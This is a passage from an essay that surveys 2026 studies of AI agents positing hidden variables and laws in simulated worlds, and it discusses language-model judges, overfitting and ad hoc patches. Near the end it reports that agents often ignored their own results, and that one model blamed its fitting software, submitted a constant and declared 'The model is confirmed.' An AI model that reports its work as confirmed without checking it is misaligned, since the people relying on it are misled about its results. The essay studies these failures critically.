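The planet Vulcan shows how POPPER could wrongly accept a posit. If the null hypothesis is that Vulcan doesn't exist, an agent might predict from it that Mercury's perihelion should show no unexplained advance. The data would refute this prediction with a tiny p-value, and POPPER would accept Vulcan because of the same anomaly that Vulcan was proposed to explain. A relevance checker ought to reject this test because the advance could have another cause, as it turned out to. But the checker would have to identify other possible causes, which few people could have done in 1859.

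Three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests to see how well the checker assesses relevance. They judged 77 per cent to be strongly relevant, while the checker approved about 85 per cent. Its scores correlated with theirs at 0.55. In a separate analysis of 128 failed runs, 17 per cent involved a test that did not follow from the hypothesis, and 36 per cent involved a misread p-value.

The guarantee also assumes that the data did not shape the hypothesis. The design agent sees only the names of tables and columns, which keeps it from choosing a test based on the result. But whoever supplied the hypothesis may have looked at the data first. The best of 1,000 useless variables will typically have a p-value of about 0.001, which gives an e-value of 15.8. If a program passed that variable on, POPPER would accept it after one test on the same data, because it does not correct for searches made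 before it started. The DiscoveryBench results may have a milder form of this problem, since researchers had probably found many of those relationships in the same data that POPPER used.

Even if POPPER accepts no more than 10 per cent of false hypotheses, most of the hypotheses it accepts can still be false. If a system generates 1,000 hypotheses and 50 are true, POPPER would accept about 30 of the true ones and about 95 of the 950 false ones, so three-quarters of its acceptances would be wrong. Huang and colleagues warn about this and point to an existing method that limits the average share of acceptances that are false. To accept 30 of the 1,000 hypotheses at the 10 per cent level, that method would require each to have an e-value of at least 333 instead of 10.

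### Language models as judges

Both systems rely on a language model's judgment at a critical step. Theorizer uses a model to decide whether a paper supports a prediction, and POPPER uses one to decide whether a test is relevant. Other systems, such as FERMIACC with its critic, have a model grade the hypothesis itself.

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such grades match expert opinion by asking scientists to rate ideas drawn from their own papers. The team used a language model to extract the puzzle behind each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They removed passages that revealed the preprints' own hypotheses, then had 26 language models propose new ones. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings, which covered each idea's novelty, feasibility and probability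 of being true, and how willing the scientist was to adopt it.

Three language models then rated the ideas using the same instructions. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure, so they accounted for at most about 12 per cent of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The models gave nearly everything a score in the upper middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores made little difference.

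The result also depended on how the researchers asked the question. When they converted the models' ratings into a choice between two ideas, the models agreed with the scientists 30 to 55 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. When they asked directly which idea was better, agreement rose to between 53 and 61 per cent. Bao and colleagues found that pairs of human peer reviewers at conferences agree about 61 per cent of the time, although on a different task, so the best direct judge agreed with the scientists about as often as reviewers agree with each other. But the models' direct choices could change when the researchers reworded the question.

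The models in that survey date from 2025, and other studies have found closer agreement. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), the three best model judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of two experts, who correlated at 0.56 with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model agreed with individual experts on 68 per cent of comparisons between AI-written research reports, while the experts agreed with one another on 58 per cent. So a current model may well predict an expert's opinion about as accurately as another expert.

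Expert ratings of untested ideas are only opinions, and the scientists in the survey gave higher probabilities to ideas that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues also trained a smaller model on the ratings, and on biology ideas its choices matched the scientists' 62 to 69 per cent of the time, depending on the measure. A model trained this way will learn the scientists' preferences along with their knowledge, so, like Schindler's coherence test, it would probably have favoured the Vulcan hypothesis in 1859.

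Later publications provide another imperfect standard. Jiang had a language model judge 200 ideas, half from a system that searched the literature and half from one that did not. The two groups received almost the same overall score, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10, but 81 per cent of the ideas from the literature search closely resembled a later paper, compared with 42 per cent of the others. Among the ideas from the literature search, those the judge rated more novel tended to do worse on a score based on the citations and publication venues of matching papers (a correlation of −0.29). We should partly expect this, because an original idea is less likely to resemble what other people go on to publish.

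The survey also found that every language model proposed null hypotheses less often than the scientists did. This could bias a system towards unnecessary posits, because "no new variable is needed" is a null hypothesis. Even a good judge can't choose a theory without a new entity if every candidate includes one.

*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026), which compared theories with data, suggests that judges may share this bias. In the study, 73 researchers and 25 language models predicted which features of academic papers go with discussing racial or gender inequality, and explained why. The models predicted more accurately than the researchers on two of four tasks, with no significant difference on the other two. Their theories were also more elaborate, typically with about five latent variables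 to the researchers' two. Two senior academics and a language model rated the theories without knowing who had written them. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.82, and both the academics and the model preferred the AI theories.

But the AI theories with more latent variables did not predict more accurately than the others, though the model judge rated them higher. After seeing the real results, the language models revised their theories and added more latent variables, raising the average from 5.2 to 6.7 for racial inequality and from 5.5 to 7.3 for gender. The researchers' theories did not become significantly more complex. We should suspect that variables added after seeing the results are ad hoc patches, yet the ratings of the AI theories hardly changed.

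Neither the human raters nor the model would have reliably identified which of those variables were real, and their close agreement would have made the ratings look more trustworthy than they were. A more direct check is to delete a latent variable from a theory and see whether the theory's predictions for new data change. If they don't, the variable can't be tested independently in that theory, even if a judge finds it plausible.

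## Simulated worlds where the hidden structure is known

Whoever writes a simulated world decides which particles, forces and hidden quantities it contains, so researchers can compare an agent's posits with what is really there. They couldn't do this for the latent variables in those theories of inequality, because no correct list of them exists. Researchers can also invent laws that appear in no textbook, so an agent can't recall the answer from its training text, as it could with Ohm's law or the orbits of the planets.

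### Twenty-two worlds with altered physics

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 small worlds in which particles obey unfamiliar laws. In one, the force between two particles keeps switching between attraction and repulsion. In another, everything drifts in the same direction, as if in a wind. In a third, ten of the particles that exert a pull are invisible.

An agent can run up to 16 rounds of experiments. In each round it chooses where to place test particles, how fast they start and when to measure them, and the simulator returns their positions with a small random error. The agent can also have software fit the constants in a formula. At the end, it submits a short explanation of the physics and a program that predicts how particles move.

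The team scores the two separately. The prediction error is the mean squared error on new particles, divided by the variance of their positions. The explanation score runs from 0 to 1, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, awards it by following a marking guide that people wrote for each world. To pass a world, an agent needs a prediction error below 0.1 and an explanation score of at least 0.9. These are the results for the best three of the 11 models:

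| Model | Explanation score | Prediction error | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 22% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 5% | 9% |

GPT-5.5 had about a fifth of Opus 4.7's prediction error, but it passed 8 worlds within five attempts, while Opus 4.7 passed 11. That gap is small, and the two explanation scores are within each other's margin of error, but GPT-5.5's much better predictions did not bring better explanations. When the team varied the number of rounds, GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after about four, while its predictions kept improving. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that the model settles on a law early and then adjusts the constants.

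The figure for five attempts is generous because the researchers could check the theories against the known answer. A scientist who ran an agent five times and got five theories would have to work out which one to believe.

Some runs failed because they tested a theory only where it was bound to succeed. In the world with the alternating force, the force varies as cos(πt/2), where t is time. At t = 0.1 it still has 99 per cent of its initial strength, and by t = 2 it has completely reversed. One run of Opus 4.7 measured over long periods, noticed the particles' velocities oscillating, and found the law in four rounds. Another run of the same model saw what looked like a steady attraction at short times, checked this at even shorter times, and confidently submitted the wrong law.

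The explanation score can also mislead. In one world, the field obeys a "fractional" version of a standard equation, and Qwen3.5 explained the motion by an ordinary inverse-square force. Its predictions were almost perfect, but the judge gave it 5 out of 10 for missing the unusual equation. If the fractional power is one half, that equation gives exactly an inverse-square force in two dimensions, with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.16, and Qwen3.5's fitted constant was 0.17. If the team used that power, the judge marked down an explanation equivalent to the official one.

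### Hidden particles that no agent proposed

The best agents consistently failed in worlds with hidden structure. In one such world, the agent controls five probes and can see 20 background particles, but it cannot see ten other particles that pull on the probes. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never proposed an unseen particle in five attempts each, although both were surely trained on many texts about dark matter.

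The models instead patched their account of the visible particles. Opus 4.7 made the visible particles pull harder, which matched the total pull at a distance. GPT-5.5 added a spring-like force towards the centre in one run and fixed orbits for the background particles. Patches like these fail close to the hidden particles. In one run a probe accelerated 6.7 times as much as the visible particles could explain, and Opus 4.7 attributed this to noise and chaotic motion.

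Another world has 30 identical-looking background particles of three types. Two types attract the probes, one three times as strongly as the other, and the third repels them. All ten runs submitted a law that gave every particle the same strength. In two of them, Opus 4.7 had inferred different strengths from the data but dropped them as overfitting. Caution about overfitting is usually sensible, but here it led the model to discard a correct posit. One more experiment could have confirmed the posit, because a probe released close to a single particle would have measured that particle's strength almost directly.

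The team had Opus 4.7 read the records of 50 failed runs and name the main cause of each. For GPT-5.5, the most common cause was never considering the right kind of law (9 of 20 failures). For Opus 4.7, it was failing to design experiments that could separate rival theories (8 of 30). These counts are only a rough guide, since Opus 4.7 was judging its own failures as well as GPT-5.5's.

### Deciding which variables exist

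Physicists call the trial form of a solution an ansatz. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tests whether agents can construct one from nothing. Its 80 simulated worlds come from 20 domains, including mechanics, ecology, chemical reactions and networks. Software generates each world at random as a program in a small modelling language, and in most domains it discards any world that matches one of 300 named laws.

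The agent is told which signals it can measure and which settings it can change, but not how many hidden variables there are or how anything interacts. Some signals may be pure noise or delayed copies of other signals. The agent runs experiments within a fixed budget and writes its theories as programs in the same language. One piece of software then fits the constants for every agent, so no agent can fail because it is bad at curve fitting.

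Each agent's last program faces hidden tests of up to three kinds:

- starting conditions or settings outside the ordinary range;
- interventions, including some that the agent could not have bought;
- runs several times longer than the standard one, and ten times longer in many worlds.

The agent solves a world without random outcomes if its average error on the worst group of tests is less than a tenth of the system's variation. These tests are far harder than predicting held-out data of the same kind. The bare claim about Mercury's perihelion, for example, would fail a test about another planet.

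OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the other seven models each solved between 17 and 24. On the 64 worlds without random outcomes, GPT-6 Astra solved 39, while older methods such as symbolic regression and small neural networks together solved 14.

To find out whether the failures came from poor data or poor theories, Ji and colleagues fitted the constants of the true structure to the experimental data from each of the 490 failed investigations. The fitted structure passed the hidden tests in 268 cases, or 55 per cent. In another 37 per cent, it passed if the fitting started from the right constants. The data were inadequate in only the remaining 9 per cent.

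They also fitted the structure of one agent's theory to another agent's data. In worlds that GPT-6 Astra had solved, its structure passed in 193 of 210 cases when fitted to a failing agent's data. The failing agents' structures passed in only 11 of 197 cases when fitted to GPT-6 Astra's data.

This is strong evidence that the agents' theories were at fault, but it doesn't show that the agents could have discovered this from their data. Data good enough to set the constants of the right structure can still fit a wrong structure equally well. Among the failed programs that ran properly in worlds without randomness, about half matched their own data closely, with a typical error below a tenth of the signals' scale. Those agents would have needed an experiment designed to refute their theory, and many had already used most of their budget.

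### A better fit and a worse theory

One investigation by DeepSeek v4.1 Flash shows how a closer fit can make a theory worse. The simulated world contained two populations and two hidden resources. DeepSeek could measure both populations and a third signal, which was just a delayed copy of the second population.

In its first program, the equation for the second population, b, included the term −0.054b³, which pulls a large population back down. The final program replaced this with a term in b² whose sign depends on how fast the experimenter supplies food. At the lowest supply rate, the fitted equation is

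rate of change of b = −0.427b + 0.441b² ≈ 0.441b(b − 0.97).

The population shrinks if b is below 0.97 and grows faster and faster without limit if b is above 0.97. A population that starts at 2 would become infinite after about 1.5 units of time, less than a fifth of a standard run.

This never happened in DeepSeek's experiments, because b stayed below 0.97 in all those at low supply rates. On DeepSeek's eight runs, the new program's error was 76 per cent lower than the first program's. On the hidden tests, one of which started both populations near 7.3, the first program's error was 0.29 and the new program's was 126. The first program also failed, since passing required an error below 0.1, but its predictions were roughly right.

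All four programs that DeepSeek submitted in this world had two latent variables, the same as the number of hidden resources, but neither variable represented a resource. Someone who only counted the variables would have missed this. The first variable followed b with a lag, the second followed the first, and together they reproduced the useless third signal.

Both latent variables are ad hoc patches, and deleting them would have revealed the mistake. Neither appears in the equations for the two populations, so every population forecast stays the same without them.

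This kind of waste was common. In worlds with useless signals, 115 of the 127 final programs tried to predict at least one of them, even though the instructions warned that some signals might be uninformative. Harmful revisions were common too, though few were as bad as DeepSeek's. Of the 510 investigations with more than one submission, 235 ended with a program that predicted worse than an earlier one, but only seven went from solving the world to failing it.

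### Correct predictions from the wrong structure

Programs could pass the hidden tests without recovering the true equations. Of the 230 that passed, only six had the same terms as the true program, and 25 had the wrong number of hidden states, even though they predicted unfamiliar interventions and long runs well. The true rate of miscounting is probably higher than 25 in 230, because 45 of the 80 worlds have no hidden states, and an agent gets the count right in those worlds by adding none.

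It is easy to see how this can happen. Suppose a population's growth depends on the total of two hidden resources, z₁ and z₂. A feed, u, replenishes them at rates A₁u and A₂u, and both lose the same fraction k per unit of time:

rate of change of z₁ = A₁u − kz₁

rate of change of z₂ = A₂u − kz₂.

Adding these gives a single equation for the total, Z:

rate of change of Z = (A₁ + A₂)u − kZ.

A program with one hidden resource therefore makes exactly the same predictions about the population as a program with two, no matter how the experimenter changes the feed or the population, or how long the run lasts. If the two loss rates differ slightly, the predictions also differ slightly, and the one-resource program can still pass. Only measuring or intervening on one resource by itself would show that there are two. The conserved numbers of particle physics were interchangeable for a similar reason.

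A program can also have the right number of hidden states and be wrong about what they do. In another ecology world, GPT-6 Astra took seven direct readings of hidden states, established that there were exactly two, and submitted a program that narrowly passed, with an error of 0.091. In the true system, each population grows on its own resource, which only the other population depletes, but in the program both populations deplete both resources. A biologist who relied on the program would make good forecasts but misunderstand how the populations compete.

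Passing the tests is still evidence that a program has the right structure. Ji and colleagues compared which variables affect which others in each final program and in the true one. Of the programs with exactly the right connections, 47 per cent passed, compared with 17 per cent of the rest. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a program has the right variables and connections by nearly three. Some of this reflects easy worlds, where agents tend to get everything right, but in worlds with both passes and failures, the passing programs usually had the more accurate connections. That is a modest increase in the odds for such demanding tests. We should expect weaker evidence from the tests that most machine-made posits have faced, including those of the dark-energy formulas, because those tests involved no intervention.

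Getting the equations right was harder than finding the hidden states. In 18 worlds with latent states, 69 final programs had the correct number of them, and eight of those programs passed. Of the 93 with the wrong number, 11 passed, almost the same rate. When the team gave four agents continuous recordings of every hidden state in these worlds, they solved 17 of 72, up from eight without the recordings. They still failed most of the time, because they got the equations wrong.

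Ji and colleagues also tested whether a mechanism found in one world helps in another. They built pairs of worlds that share a mechanism but differ in their other equations. Agents that held a correct program for the first world solved the second in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. In control worlds that lacked the mechanism, the figures were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64, so a correct program helped mainly where the mechanism was present. Agents holding a program that had failed in the first world solved the second in only 1 of 29 attempts. Reuse in a different system therefore looks like a good test of a posit, much as the Moon's motion was for Newton's inverse-square law.

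### What agents do with contrary evidence

Some of these agents already had the evidence against their theories. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents use such evidence in more than 25,000 runs across eight domains, from routine molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in a simulated chemistry laboratory.

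For a sample of these runs, a language model labelled each step of the agent's written reasoning as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment, and marked which steps depended on which. The team then looked for patterns in the labels:

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent obtained a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
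| The agent revised a belief because evidence contradicted it | 26% |
| Several independent tests bore on the same hypothesis | 7% |

The 68 per cent is the share of runs in which agents ignored evidence, not the share of results they ignored, so one neglected measurement may be enough for a run to count. The 26 per cent looks low partly because an agent whose first idea is right has nothing to revise. Ignoring evidence was most common in routine tasks (82 per cent), where it may matter least. But the rate was still 60 per cent in tasks that required agents to form and test hypotheses, and 63 per cent of those runs contained an untested claim.

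The labels seem reliable. On a sample of 25 runs, the model agreed with human experts about 96 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. There are no matching figures for human scientists, so it is hard to say how unusual the agents are. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all much weaker than the leading models in Ji and colleagues' study.

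Newer models can make the same mistake. In one of Ji and colleagues' worlds, Claude Fable 5.1, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek all left out the lines of code connecting the experimental settings to the equations, so changing a setting had no effect on their programs' predictions. Claude tried a very small example, noticed the lines were missing and solved the world. Kimi attributed the problem to the fitting software and submitted a constant as its answer, writing, "The model is confirmed."

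Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the way such agents work cannot justify the knowledge they produce. One of them, Kevin Jablonka, makes the same point in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, saying that scientists can't typically trust a result unless they also trust the process behind it. This is too strong for a posit that someone has tested independently. Galle's sighting of Neptune would have been equally good evidence for the planet if Le Verrier had ignored half his data. But most posits are untested when they first appear, and the process is then much of what we can judge them by.

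Researchers disagree about whether better software around the model would help. Ríos-García and colleagues compared two such set-ups and found that the choice between them accounted for 1.5 per cent of the explained variation in success, against 41.4 per cent for the model's reasoning ability. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) is consistent with this. Its test gives agents a list of candidate mechanisms, yet the best model's accuracy was 0.61, and changing to a four-step prompt made no clear difference to any of the nine models.

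*Schema* (2026) reports the opposite for a more ambitious design, in which agents must express their beliefs about an unfamiliar environment as a working program and keep testing and correcting it. The paper claims human-level discovery of mechanisms, and the agents solved all 21 public games in one benchmark. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) also found that models with good supporting software did well in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. The models took about 24 actions on average to recognise a mechanism after first triggering it, while people took about 91.

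These findings are compatible, since Ríos-García and colleagues tried only two fairly simple set-ups. A program that makes a wrong prediction is also harder to overlook than a doubtful sentence in a long paragraph. But Ji and colleagues' agents also wrote working programs, and most of them still failed, so writing programs isn't enough by itself. In a game, a wrong belief causes problems within a few moves, whereas DeepSeek's unstable equation caused none until the hidden tests.

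### Exploring without a question

In all these studies, the agents knew they were looking for a law. Le Verrier also started with a known anomaly, since someone else had already noticed that Uranus was in the wrong place. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models would notice an anomaly without being told there might be one.

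Twelve models were put in a simulated room with a few balls and boxes and asked to explore freely and report what they learned. They had up to 100 turns, in which they could push, throw and carry objects and build simple instruments. Fourteen versions of the room each had one altered law, such as heavier objects falling more slowly, and a fifteenth had ordinary physics. To count as a discovery, a report had to state the altered law completely and support every claim with recorded experiments. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether reports met these two requirements.

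GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7 per cent of its runs, and the other 11 models made none. Nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's reports had proper support, but only 19 per cent stated the full law. One showed that the red balls it tested attract each other but did not establish how the force depends on distance. Claude Opus 5 stated the right law almost as often, in 16.7 per cent of runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. It explored for about twice as many turns as GPT-6 Astra, so its reports may have contained more claims, and one unsupported claim was enough for a report to fail.

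The difference between noticing an anomaly and missing it could be small. In one room, a red ball drifts north, and pushing or throwing any object stops the drift for a while. GPT-6 Astra saw the red ball start moving while it was holding the blue one, postponed its planned collision, and measured the delay until it worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its plan.

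GPT-6 Astra also designed a good test to distinguish between two explanations. When a red ball and a blue ball collided, both changed colour, and a second collision changed them back. The balls might have been swapping colours, or each might have been flipping to the other colour. Collisions between a red ball and a blue one fit both explanations, so GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls, which should both stay red if balls swap colours and both turn blue if they flip. Both stayed red, which supports the swapping explanation.

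Telling GPT-6 Astra to look for altered laws, with a clue about each one, raised its discovery rate only to 28.6 per cent. Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 did not improve the rate, because the model still stopped after about 40. Removing its ability to build instruments reduced the rate to 4.8 per cent.

The room with ordinary physics gives some idea of how often models posit things that do not exist. The judge rejected 36 per cent of the reports from this room, for claiming an altered law or for explaining ordinary events without good evidence. DeepSeek Flash, for example, noticed that a ball travelled further on a grey tile and concluded that the tile, which was only decoration, had lower friction. The ball had already been moving before each push, so differences in its starting speed could explain the distances. Starting the ball from rest each time would have been a fair test.

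### From simulated worlds to real ones

Simulated worlds are easier than real ones in one important respect, because the right answer is always available. Ji and colleagues' agents can always write the true program in the language provided, and the team accepts a world only if a feasible set of experiments is enough to fit that program. Scientists studying the real world have no such guarantee. If an agent in 1859 had a modelling language that contained Newton's law of gravitation and any number of extra planets, its best program for Mercury's orbit would probably have included Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

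The simulated data are also cleaner than real data. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds contain few particles and no faulty instruments, only a small amount of random noise. Real studies also suffer from unrepresentative samples and from unmeasured causes that produce misleading correlations. *CausalGame* (2026) built such problems into 14 simulated scenarios and tested 30 leading models on them. The models consistently failed to find the underlying mechanism, and correlations misled them. Their main weakness was reasoning about hidden mechanisms under these conditions, so success in a cleaner simulation may be weak evidence that a model would succeed in a field like sociology or medicine.

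In another respect, simulated worlds are harder. Ji and colleagues' software assembles many of its equations at random, so knowing real ecology or mechanics barely helps an agent predict the hidden variables. A scientist who posits a planet, an enzyme or a new use for a phage's tail can draw on a great deal of well-supported theory, which provides the kind of reason Schindler's definition requires. An agent that knows the literature can do the same. Success rates in random worlds may therefore underestimate what the same agent could do on a problem close to established knowledge. They are probably a better guide to how it would do when a posit breaks with that knowledge.

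The tests are the hardest part to reproduce outside a simulation. Ji and colleagues can start a population at six times its normal size, run the system for ten times as long and read a hidden variable directly, but cosmologists can do none of this with dark energy. Yang and colleagues note that applying their method to open scientific questions would first require a way to judge findings when nobody knows the answer.

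Researchers can use simulation to measure how often their own system goes wrong. A laboratory could generate datasets that resemble its real data, with the same instruments, gaps and noise, and put a hidden variable in half of them. It could then count how often the system finds the variable when it is present and how often it reports one when it is absent. Alexander and colleagues ran a small version of the test for false reports when they searched simulated data from a universe with a cosmological constant. Repeating such a search a few hundred times would give a false-alarm rate for posits of that kind, to the extent that the simulated data contain the same faults as the real data.
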